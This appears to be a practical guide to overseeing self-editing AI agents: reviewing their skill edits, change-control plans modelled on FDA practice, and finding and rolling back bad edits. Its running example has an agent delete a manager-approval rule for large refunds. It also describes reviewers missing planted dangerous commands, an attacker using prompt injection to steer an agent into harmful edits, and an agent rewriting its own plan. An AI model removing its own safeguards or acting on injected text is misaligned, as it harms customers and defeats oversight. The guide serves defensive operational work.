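The content of those people's comments differed more. On agent-written changes, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on changes written by people. A person may give such an instruction with or without reading the change carefully. Duma and colleagues therefore warn against treating review activity as a measure of human oversight. A person can also read a change closely without commenting.

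Agents' changes may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. An operator who estimates six minutes per proposal can check that estimate by timing a few real reviews.

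### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts.

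That number alone doesn't show that anyone was rubber-stamping. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, c the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of good ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f

Suppose three requests in a hundred are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those three and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but lets nearly all the bad ones through. The operator has to know which requests were bad to tell the two reviewers apart.

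Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

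These testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but the rejections at least show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. A skill proposal is more like a plan than a command, because it describes how the agent will do future work. But if reviewers got twenty proposals a day, most of them harmless, the proposals might start to feel more like permission prompts.

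### When people trust the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens also make rejection take more effort, because the reviewer must explain what is wrong, while approving takes one click. Asking for a short reason in both cases would reduce this difference.

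Wrong AI advice can mislead even experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a test in which medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. The rate when the advice was wrong must be higher, because the 560 include assessments where it was right. In another 29 assessments, good advice corrected a mistake. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

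The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that resembled their own work, whereas many of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. A manager who knows the refund policy and is accountable for the money may therefore do much better than Anthropic's testers. The company should give refund edits to that manager rather than to whoever is free.

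### Spending review time on the riskiest edits

With risk tiers, the company could spend less time on review and still read the risky edits more closely. Suppose three of the day's 20 proposals affect money, permissions, scripts or a skill's description. The manager spends 20 minutes on each of these and six minutes on each of three others picked at random. That takes 78 minutes instead of 120, and each risky edit gets more than three times as much review time as before.

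Edits have to be sorted into the right tiers, though, so an agent shouldn't choose the tier for its own edit. A program can assign it, for example by looking for amounts of money and words such as "ask", "must" and "never". The program has to search deleted lines as well as new ones. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, as a change plan does, but their study didn't test whether this works.

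Random sampling shows how well the sorting works but does little to protect customers from a particular bad edit. At three proposals a day, or 15 a week, the manager has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>) of seeing at least one bad edit in the first week if 5% of the supposedly safe edits are bad. If 1% are bad, the chance is 14%, and it takes 12 weeks to reach 84%. Meanwhile, most of the bad edits go into use. When the manager finds one, the company should check similar edits from the same period and adjust the sorting rule.

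A limit on the number of proposals is simpler. If each agent can submit only one a week, the review takes two hours a week instead of two hours a day. But urgent corrections then need another route, and agents may pack several changes into one proposal, which makes it harder to read. A limit on length helps keep proposals readable and may do little harm to performance. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, Feng, Wang and Sun (2026) compared four methods of updating skills. The one that rewrote the most brought only a limited improvement, while their own method was the most accurate and made fairly compact changes. In the skills benchmark, short documentation raised scores by 19.0 percentage points and the longest by only 0.7, though just five tasks had documentation that long.

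### Testing the reviewer with planted edits

The support company can run a small version of Anthropic's experiment by adding invented bad edits to the queue. One might rewrite the refund steps as pleasant prose and leave out the manager. Another might change a script's limit from 100 to 1000, or widen a description to "any customer complaint". The system must discard a planted edit even if someone approves it. The company should tell reviewers that some edits are planted, but not which ones, so that the exercise doesn't feel like a trap.

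Two planted edits a week give 20 results in ten weeks. If the manager catches ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 27% to 73%. That range is too wide to compare two good reviewers, but the test would reveal one who catches almost nothing. The results also show which kinds of edit people miss. A manager who finds every deleted sentence but no changed scripts needs a programmer to share the work.

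Automatic reviewers need the same test. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that sets up other agents. Under these instructions, a reviewer that has only approved good drafts counts as untested. Before finishing, the setup agent must submit a deliberately poor draft and confirm that the reviewer finds the specific fault and gets it fixed.

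### Model reviewers

For obviously dangerous commands, having people review everything adds very little to a good automatic check. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The danger of a command that deletes a database is clear from the command itself, but a bad skill edit may be wrong only because it conflicts with a policy that isn't in the text. The reviewer that Feng and colleagues built is closer to what someone operating skills needs. It compares the old and new skill and gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for keeping the useful old rules and one for adding a general principle instead of a patch for a single case. The system adopts the edit only if both scores are at least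 0.5. The refund edit should fail on both, since it drops a rule and is based on one conversation, but the reviewer is given only the text and might interpret "approved" to mean that managers had changed the policy.

The experiments provided little direct evidence that this reviewer helps. In some groups of tasks, agents scored slightly higher without it, probably because it had rejected some useful edits. Feng and colleagues argue that review pays off later by keeping bad edits from accumulating. This is plausible, but they support it more with argument than with measurement. Their scores also count only correct answers to test questions, so they wouldn't show the loss of a spending limit.

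Adding more model reviewers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because models tend to notice the same things. Three reviewers that each missed 11% of bad edits independently would all miss only about one bad edit in 750. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. The support company would probably gain more from one model and one manager than from three models.

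*SkillEvo* (2026) splits the review of edits to a customer support system between an automatic rule and a person. The rule rejects any edit that deletes established facts from the live version, and the person has to confirm every edit that passes. This saves the person from reading proposals with an obvious fault, but the rule protects the $100 limit only if someone has listed it among the facts to protect.

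### Summaries that help and summaries that mislead

A summary can save a reviewer from reading 200 lines, but it can also leave out the most important one. If the support agent describes its own edit as "simplified the refund steps", the description is accurate, but the reviewer still doesn't know what changed. A separate model should write the summary from both versions of the skill and the evidence, without seeing the agent's explanation.

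A model's explanation of its edit should also be easy to check. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase people's reliance on bad advice, but they reduce it when checking the advice is much easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can confirm "The old version required a manager's approval above $100, and no line in the new version does" in a few seconds, whereas "This edit looks safe" gives them nothing to check. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, so a reviewer could judge the diff before reading the model's verdict.

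None of this necessarily makes review faster. In an experiment described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), programmers who received an automated review saved no time, probably because they had to read and double-check its comments. Current models write much better reviews, but someone still has to check them. For a two-line change such as the refund edit, the diff is shorter than most summaries, and the manager's six minutes are better spent reading the conversation that led to the edit.

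## Agreeing in advance which changes are allowed: the medical device precedent

A manager who spends two hours a day reviewing edits could save some of that time by deciding the common cases once. In a *change plan*, people agree in advance which changes to allow, how to test each one and what to do if it fails. Medical device makers in the US already use such plans, under a law written to allow them.

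### Why device makers needed plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before a company can sell them. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, it generally has to make a new submission. This is awkward for machine-learning software, which a company can retrain on new data as often as it likes. One recent FDA review took 130 days. At that pace, a company that retrained its software every three months would finish the next version before the agency had decided on the last one.

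In December 2022 Congress added section 515C (U.S. Code *§ 360e–4*) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a company change a medical device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* the FDA has already authorised. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get an unsafe or ineffective device authorised by promising to improve it later.

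The FDA's current guidance for AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a December 2024 version. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), plans can cover manual or automatic updates, whether for every device or for a single hospital or patient.

### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the changes the company intends to make.
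- The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends keeping the list of planned changes short and specific, and linking each change to its own test. The company has to set the pass marks beforehand. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses in performance can't add up unnoticed.

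If a new version fails its test, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if it finds that the failure's cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. It can't rerun the test just in the hope that the failure was bad luck.

The FDA gives less attention to rollback. In an appendix of questions for companies to consider, it asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable".

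The agency will also consider plans for software that updates itself while in use, the closest parallel to a self-editing agent. It acknowledges that such software is more complex, suggests limiting what an automatic update can change, and recommends discussing the idea with the agency before submitting.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices, including these four:

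| Device | A change under the plan | A change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with about the same share of real emergencies detected | Predicting an emergency before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Support for two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Support for a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
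| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better recommendations for patients with one condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

An improvement can still fall outside the plan. The intensive care software detects emergencies as well as before and can now also predict them, but nobody has agreed how to test a prediction. In the ventilator example, the plan allows the improvement, but the company needs a new submission because it didn't follow the agreed test.

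The FDA calls a failure to follow the plan a deviation. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the agency can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. Companies can't easily avoid this by rewriting the plan, since the FDA expects that most changes to a plan will need a new submission.

### Principles shared with Canada and the UK

In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published five principles for these plans in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. A plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. According to Med-Tech News' *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada publish five guiding principles*, a "focused and bounded" plan describes the specific changes that a manufacturer intends to make.

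For the invented refund agent, "correct the returns address" would meet that principle, but "improve the refund skill" would not. The other principles are harder to apply to a single edit. The FDA's worked examples are more useful, because an operator could agree with all five principles and still not know whether to let an agent reword a step.

### One device from plan to update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans and gives doctors a yes-or-no result on whether a scan suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record, the agency received a submission to add a change plan on 30 June 2025 and cleared it 130 days later, on 7 November.

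The plan allows three kinds of change, according to the FDA's clearance documents (2025). The company can alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs other than images while keeping the original ones. The new version must perform at least about as well as the old one in statistical tests similar to those used for the original device.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. IMVARIA's chief executive co-wrote it. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The company ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected the disease in 41.0% of those 83, and version 2 detected it in 44.6%. Of the patients without the disease, version 1 cleared 86.6% and version 2 cleared 88.0%.

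These percentages imply that the two versions gave different results for ten patients, and that version 2 was correct for eight of them. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The study therefore doesn't establish that version 2 is better, but the plan required only *non-inferiority*, which means showing that the new version isn't worse by more than a set margin, in this case ten percentage points. To pass, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie above −10. For the share of patients detected, the interval ran from −1.2 to +9.1, so version 2 passed easily.

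Ten points is a generous margin when the starting figure is 41%, because a new version could detect almost a quarter fewer patients than version 1 and still count as non-inferior. The company also required the new version to detect more than 30% of people with the disease and clear more than 80% of those without it.

The company tested version 2 on the same patient scans as version 1. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* had already noted that these scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and that the results might not apply to newer equipment. Reusing the scans allows a fair comparison between the versions, but it doesn't show whether the results apply to newer equipment.

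Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as part of the device's original authorisation, but FDA records show that the plan was cleared more than a year later. The date matters because a margin is a fair test only if the company chose it before seeing the new version's results. An operator with a change plan should keep it in a repository, where the commits show what the rules were when each edit was accepted.

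Version 1 is still used as a fallback. Lung capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so the system used only the old model for them.

### How common the plans are

Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a pre-agreed plan for changes, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where software often has a single measurable job, such as detecting one condition on a scan. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

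A company may not have used its authorised plan, so these counts don't measure how well the plans work. Outsiders may also find that hard to check. The FDA recommends describing the planned changes and tests in a device's public summary, but the summaries often leave out basic facts about testing. Only 26 of the 168 summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity, and 73 gave their sex. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether an update would work equally well for everyone.

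### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. Providers of high-risk AI systems must put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and repeat it after any substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

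The article doesn't specify whether "continue to learn" includes an agent that edits its own stored text while its model stays the same. This probably doesn't matter for the refund agent, since customer refunds aren't among the high-risk uses the Act lists. It could matter for an agent that sorts job applications, because that use is on the list.

As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 for most listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check which dates are now in force.

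### A change plan for the refund agent

Here is a plan the support company might adopt. The person responsible for refund policy approves it, and a program that the agent can't edit enforces it.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Release 41, with the same model, system prompt, tools and settings |
| Allowed edits | A. Correct an address, link or opening time to match the company's website. B. Reword steps 1, 2 or 4 without changing their meaning or order. C. Add a tip on finding an order, with support from at least three conversations on different days |
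| Forbidden edits | Any change to step 3, the description, scripts, tools or settings. Any added or deleted line about money, managers or permission. Any change to this plan or its tests. Anything not on the allowed list |
| Size limit | Five changed lines per edit, and 20 in total before a person must approve a new starting point |
| Tests | 20 requests for refunds above $100, with new amounts each time and always including $101. 60 ordinary requests, on both the new text and the starting point |
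| Thresholds | The agent asks a manager all 20 times, and completes at most three fewer ordinary requests than the starting point |
| Failed test | Record the result and discard the edit. Test again only if a person finds a fault in the test |
| Rollback trigger | One payment above $100 without a manager's recorded approval. The program restores the starting point and blocks self-edits until a person allows them again |
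| Reporting | Log each diff, its evidence and its results the same day. Every week, send the policy owner all accepted and rejected edits and a diff against the starting point |

The agent's original refund edit changes step 3, so the program would send it to a person without running any tests. An edit outside the plan may still be good, so it goes through ordinary review, just as a device change outside a plan goes back to the FDA.

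A ten-point margin like Fibresolve's would be far too loose for the approval limit, since it could let the agent skip the manager's approval on one large refund in ten. So only the ordinary requests have a margin. If release 41 completes 95% of them, this threshold rejects a harmless edit about 7% of the time and detects a drop in the completion rate to 85% nearly 80% of the time. It fails to detect a drop to 92% about 75% of the time, which is one reason for the limit on total changes.

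Category B is the weakest part of the plan because a program can check which lines changed, but can't reliably check whether their meaning did. Suppose the agent shortens step 2 from "Check the customer's reason against the returns policy" to "Check the customer's reason". This looks like a rewording, and the agent would still ask a manager about every large refund. The tests would catch the change only if some of the ordinary requests had reasons that the policy doesn't accept. The company should probably start with category A alone, where a program can compare each correction with the website.

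### Where the comparison breaks down

IMVARIA could allow changes as broad as a new model architecture because Fibresolve's output stayed the same, a yes or no about one disease. The company could also compare that output with doctors' diagnoses, 94.7% of which used surgical tissue. An edit to a skill can change whom the agent asks, what it promises customers or which tools it uses, and no single score covers all of that. An operator therefore can't rely on measurement to reveal a bad change as much as a device maker can, so the list of allowed edits has to be much narrower.

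Agents also change far more often. If the company runs 20 agents and each drafts one edit a day, testing every edit on 80 requests takes 1,600 runs a day. Together the agents handle only 800 real refund requests a day, if each is as busy as the first. Combining a day's edits into one release would cut the testing to 80 runs, plus 60 on the starting point, but when a combined release fails, someone has to find out which edit caused the failure.

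The refund agent is also exposed to prompt injection, which isn't normally a concern with a CT scan. An attacker who knew the plan could try to get the agent to draft a harmful edit that fits an allowed category, such as a tip on finding orders that sends the agent to a fake order-tracking page. The company therefore shouldn't publish the detailed rules, and category C should exclude any new web address.

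The FDA is also independent of the companies whose plans it reviews, and it can punish a company that ignores its plan. The support company writes and approves its own plan, and the agent faces no penalty for breaking it. Technical enforcement is therefore more important here than it is for devices. If the agent could edit the plan or its tests, it could add step 3 to the allowed list and then make the change.

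The rules about procedure carry over better because they don't depend on a single measure of performance. An operator can set thresholds before seeing results, compare every version with the one a person approved, keep records of failures, and treat a change to the plan as seriously as a change to the agent.

The time savings may be modest at first. If five of the 20 daily edits are factual corrections that would each take six minutes to review, category A saves the manager 30 minutes out of two hours. The weekly reports provide evidence for widening the plan, but that evidence builds slowly. Even if the first 100 corrections, about a month's worth, were all good, the true share of bad ones could still be almost 3%, and the company would have learned nothing about how well the agent rewords a step.

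## Finding a bad change and returning to a good version

Some bad edits will get past both tests and reviewers, so an operator needs a way to undo one that is already in use. *SkillLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing skills, notes that most studies are about building skill libraries and neglect debugging and maintenance. Much of the procedure below therefore comes from ordinary software practice and the documentation of agent programs.

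Suppose the support agent removed the manager's approval from its refund skill on 24 November, and on 1 December a bookkeeper finds a $150 refund with no manager's name on it. The company would then:

1. Confirm the fault by giving a test copy of the agent a $150 request.
2. Stop further self-edits, and block payments above $100 in the payment tool.
3. Copy the skills, memory, saved versions and session logs to a separate place.
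4. Find the edit that caused the fault.
5. Choose what to restore.
6. Restore it and start new sessions.
7. Test the result.
8. Keep the agent from learning the same thing again.

The fourth step can take days. If the company has a *known-good version*, meaning an earlier version or release set with evidence that it worked acceptably, it can switch to it right after the third step and look for the cause later.

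### Warning signs and what they miss

The usual signals would all have missed the refund edit:

| Signal | Faults it can reveal | Why it misses the refund edit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints | Wrong addresses, refused refunds | Customers who get their money sooner don't complain |
| Task success | Refunds that fail or stop halfway | An unapproved refund counts as a completed task |
| Cost per task | Loops, repeated tool calls, bloated skills | The agent skips a step, so the cost falls slightly |
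| How often each skill loads | A description that matches too many or too few requests | The description is the same |

The company would have done better to track the share of refunds above $100 that have a manager's approval on record. That share would have dropped from 100% to zero on the first day. A company needs a separate measure for any rule that can be broken without anyone complaining.

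Skill activation is also a noisy signal. The agent loads its refund skill about 280 times a week. If requests arrive independently, chance will move the weekly total between about 247 and 313. A narrower description that loses one request in ten would lower the total to about 252, which is still within that range. Hermes Agent counts how often the agent views, loads and patches each skill, but according to Nous Research it leaves out skills that came with the program or from a public library. The counts are running totals, so an operator has to save them regularly to see a change.

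*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a system that keeps a harm count for each skill. After a harmful outcome, the system raises the count of every skill the agent had retrieved for that task, and it retires any skill whose count crosses a threshold. This can penalize skills that didn't contribute to the harm. For example, if a greeting skill loads in every conversation, its count rises whenever the agent issues a bad refund. The counts are a reasonable way to decide which skills to inspect first, but they are a weak reason to remove one.

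### Stopping self-edits and saving the evidence

Self-edits have to stop early because each new one can push out an old version the company needs. In OpenClaw, the operator has to turn off background learning and deny the agent the skill-editing tool, which the agent could otherwise still use when a user asks. In Hermes, `hermes curator pause` stops only the periodic maintenance. The agent can still edit skills during conversations and in its background reviews, so the operator should also turn on write approval for skills and memory.

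OpenClaw's *Collection review* includes recovery instructions for an older kind of backup, and the same steps would suit most systems. The operator copies the whole backup and the current files, including hidden ones, to a private folder outside the live system and compares the copies there. If any file can't be copied, the operator should stop rather than work from a partial copy. The support company should also save the session logs and note the model version and settings in use, since it may change the version or settings during the repair.

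### Checking that a skill is to blame

A bad result can come from the model, the stored text or a tool, and someone who misidentifies the source will repair the wrong part. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which people blamed the model for problems caused by poisoned shared memory, and warns that operators may retrain a model when they need to isolate its memory.

*CARE* (2026), a paper on customer service agents in commercial use, describes a system that replays a failed case where it can. It varies the model, the skill and prompt, and the tools independently. If the replays can't isolate the cause, the system records several causes or "unknown". Suppose the tool for contacting managers had broken on 24 November. The agent might then pay large refunds without approval even with the original third step, and making that step stricter wouldn't fix the tool.

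Logs can help when a replay isn't possible. *AECG* (2026) has two model judges separately read the record of a failure. A judge may blame a skill only if a specific clause in it matches something the agent did in the steps leading to the failure, because loading a skill doesn't prove that the agent followed it. The system counts the failure against a skill only if both judges blame the same one. This rule is strict enough to miss some faulty skills, but operators should have strong evidence before deleting a procedure that may be useful.

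### Searching by halving

The quickest way to find the refund edit is to compare the current skill with the last approved version and read the deleted lines. If the cause isn't clear from the diffs, the company can repeatedly halve the range of versions it has to search, which Git calls *bisection*.

Suppose the agent has made 64 self-edits since the last good version. The company first tests the version after edit 32. If that version skips the manager, the cause is among the first 32 edits; otherwise it is among the last 32. Each test halves the number of edits that could be the cause, so six tests are enough (2<sup>6</sup> = 64). If edit 23 is the cause, the company tests the versions after edits 32, 16, 24, 20, 22 and 23.

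Splitting the history unevenly is sometimes better than splitting it in the middle. *BISCEPTER* (2026) uses the delays recorded for a software project's past bugs to estimate where a new bug is likely to be, and splits the history by probability instead of by number of changes. An operator can use provenance records in a similar way. If only eight of the 64 edits touched text about refunds, searching those eight first takes three tests.

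*Time Travel* (2025) lists the assumptions behind halving: every version before the culprit is good, every version from the culprit onward is bad, and the test gives consistent answers. Agents often break the last assumption. Suppose an agent always asked the manager about large refunds before the bad edit, but now skips the manager on one in ten. A faulty version would pass a test of 20 large requests 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). If all six tested versions contain the fault, the chance of judging every one correctly is 46%. Raising that to 95% takes 46 requests per version, or 276 in all.

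Small declines in quality take many more runs to trace. To have the same 95% chance of tracing a fall in task success from 80% to 77%, the company would need about 4,300 runs for each comparison and about 26,000 for the whole search. It would do better to return to a known-good release, even if it never learns which edit caused the decline.

It should also retest the first and last versions before it starts. If the version from before all 64 edits now skips the manager too, the edits can't fully explain the problem, and the cause may be a change to the model, a tool or a setting.

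Halving finds only one of the edits when two cause harm only together. In the earlier example, the approval rule appeared in both the system prompt and the refund skill. Suppose edit 9 removed it from the prompt and edit 23 removed it from the skill. The agent kept asking managers for approval until edit 23, so the search ends there and misses edit 9. Reversing edit 23 brings the approvals back but leaves the company with one safeguard instead of two.

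To check for this, the company can apply edit 23 alone to the starting version. If the agent still asks a manager, another edit must be involved. The company can then search the first 22 edits with edit 23 added to each version it tests, which takes up to five more comparisons.

### Three ways to go back

| | Reverse one edit | Restore a snapshot | Switch to an earlier release set |
|---|---|---|---|
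| What changes | The text that one edit changed | Every file in the snapshot | Model, prompts, skills, tools and settings |
| Later good edits | Stay, unless they overlap with the bad one | Disappear until someone adds them again | Disappear until someone adds them again |
| What it requires | Knowing which edit was bad | A copy from before the fault | A full manifest and a model that is still available |
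| When it fits | One edit with a known effect | A clean-up that damaged many skills | An unknown cause, or a change to the model or prompt |

Only restoring a release set brings back a combination that somebody has already tested. Reversing one edit can produce text that never existed before, and a restored snapshot may have to work with a newer prompt or model, so the result of either method needs testing before the agent uses it.

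Operators without saved versions have fewer options. Gumloop's *Skills Don't Have Version History* explains that users of the company's agent-building product can upload their own backup, or return to the conversation where the agent made the edit and ask it to reconstruct the old text. Gumloop calls the second method "best-effort, not guaranteed", because the model has to reproduce the text from whatever the conversation contains.

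### Hermes Agent's snapshots and single-entry rollback

Hermes can restore either its whole collection of skills or only the files that one edit changed. It automatically takes a snapshot of the collection only before an optional pass in which a model merges skills. That pass is off by default, so a standard installation has no automatic snapshots. An operator can take a snapshot at any time with `hermes curator backup`.

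By default, Hermes keeps two snapshots. Suppose the merging pass runs every Sunday and the agent makes a bad edit on a Monday. The previous day's snapshot is clean, but the next two both contain the edit, and the second replaces the clean one. If nobody notices the edit for two weeks, no clean snapshot is left. The operator can prevent this by raising the limit or keeping a copy elsewhere. Snapshots cover only live skills, so restoring one leaves the agent's memory unchanged.

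Hermes saves the current skills before it restores a snapshot. According to Nous Research, it also records the current state before it reverses a single ledger entry. If it can't make that record, it changes nothing, whereas an ordinary edit goes ahead even when the ledger fails.

Reversing a single entry restores the whole of each file that the edit changed and deletes any files that it created. If the agent has improved other lines of the refund skill since 24 November, reversing that day's entry removes those improvements too, and someone has to copy them back from the safety record.

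### OpenClaw's undo and its missing versions

An OpenClaw user can reverse a background review's change by pressing the Undo button or typing "undo" in the conversation. OpenClaw's agent restores a saved version, while Gumloop's has to reconstruct the text. For older changes, OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes a command that lists each recent change with its saved version and whether the agent, a background review, automatic maintenance or a user made it. Another command saves the current version and then restores the chosen one.

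If the operator doesn't specify a version, OpenClaw restores the newest saved one. Suppose the agent made two more edits to the refund skill after removing the manager's approval. The newest saved version dates from just before the last edit, so it still lacks the approval. Running the command again should restore the copy saved during the first run, not an older version. To restore the approval, the operator has to find and specify the version from before 24 November.

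A good version may not exist for edits made just before the October beta. According to the community guide to OpenClaw, background reviews at that time kept no copy of the text they replaced. If a background review had removed the manager's approval on 1 October, the oldest saved version could already contain the fault.

Earlier OpenClaw documentation describes other gaps. The comparison screen labelled missing versions and didn't try to reconstruct them, but it left out supporting files and the header that contains a skill's description. An operator could therefore see no difference between two versions of a skill that loaded for different requests. OpenClaw's *Gateway methods* explains that some backups also became records that can't be restored automatically, because the saved records don't establish which agent owned the skills.

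### Files that a Git checkout leaves behind

A common way to restore an old snapshot in Git is `git checkout <commit> -- .`, which copies every file from the chosen commit into the current folder but doesn't remove files added since then. *Git Is an Agent Database* (Bob, 2026) describes a rollback tool for coding agents that avoids this problem.

Suppose the support agent created a skill called `quick-refunds` on 25 November, with an instruction to pay refunds of any size immediately. On 1 December the company checks out the files from 23 November. The refund skill is correct again, but `quick-refunds` is still in the folder, and the agent may load it for the next impatient customer.

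Bob's tool uses `git read-tree --reset -u` instead, which makes the tracked files match the snapshot exactly. Git doesn't delete files it has never tracked, so the operator should first commit everything in the folder. That commit also provides a safety copy, as in Hermes.

### Reversing the refund line and keeping two later edits

Suppose the agent made two useful edits to the refund skill after 24 November. It changed the first step to allow searching by email, and it added a fifth step about telling customers which card the money will go to. `git revert` makes a new commit that undoes one earlier commit. Applied to the refund edit, it produces this diff:

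```
 1. Look up the order by number or email; confirm payment.
 2. Check the customer's reason against the returns policy.
-3. Refunds over $100 are approved; issue them directly.
+3. Ask a manager before refunding more than $100.
 4. Issue the refund and send a confirmation.
 5. Tell the customer which card the money will go to.
```

Both useful edits survive because they changed other lines, and an unchanged line separates each of them from the third step. If a later edit had changed the third step, for example by adding "and record the reason", Git would have reported a conflict and someone would have had to write the new line.

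A later edit is more dangerous when it depends on the bad one without touching the same text. Suppose the fifth step were "Tell the customer that the money will arrive within two days," which the agent learned in a week when no refund had to wait for a manager. Git reverses the change to the third step without a conflict, and the agent then promises the money within two days to a customer whose $150 refund waits all weekend for approval. Someone has to change the fifth step to say "within two days of approval."

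The company can find such edits by listing every change made by a session that had loaded the faulty skill. It should also close sessions that began before the repair. According to OpenClaw, running sessions keep the instructions they started with, so an open session could keep paying large refunds after the file is fixed.

### How an operator knows that a version was good

The version in use just before the first complaint may already contain the fault, which could have gone unnoticed for weeks. Calling a version known-good requires evidence about the behaviour that matters. Suppose the original refund skill passed all 60 of its tests, and the agent then asked a manager about all 120 large refunds in a month of service. With no failures in 180 cases, the true failure rate is probably below 1.7%, at 95% confidence.

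That evidence covers only what the company checked, and only for that period. If the returns warehouse moved on 26 November, the skill from 23 November has the old address. The company should therefore run the current regression suite on the restored version and add a test for the fault that prompted the rollback. It should also check the edits it is about to discard for facts that are still true, such as the new address.

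It is best to mark a version as known-good when it passes its tests and to keep a copy outside the agent program. OpenClaw and Hermes both discard old versions by number or size, regardless of how good they were.

### Old text with a new model

Restoring a skill brings back its old text but not the model that used it. A skill's usefulness can shift when the model using it changes, which *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) treats as a problem in its own right.

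Suppose the company moved to a new model on 28 November and restores the old refund skill on 1 December. The old model applied the rule "Ask a manager before refunding more than $100" to the whole refund. The new one might apply it to each payment and split a $150 refund into two payments of $75. The company would still have unapproved refunds, even though every hash matched the known-good skill.

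If the old model is still available, the company can run the same requests with the old skill on both models. If only the new model fails, the company can go back to the old model for now or write a clearer rule, such as "Ask a manager if the customer's refunds for one order total more than $100." If the provider has shut the old model down, the restored skill and the new model are an untested combination, no matter how long the company used the skill before.

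### Keeping the agent from learning it again

The three approvals that prompted the refund edit are still in the session log, and they or a similar conversation could lead the agent to propose it again. The company should record why it reversed the edit, in a place the agent reads before it proposes another. Feng and colleagues' system does part of this. It keeps a record of each rejected edit and leaves the original skill unchanged. The company also has to correct any notes or other skills that repeat the false rule.

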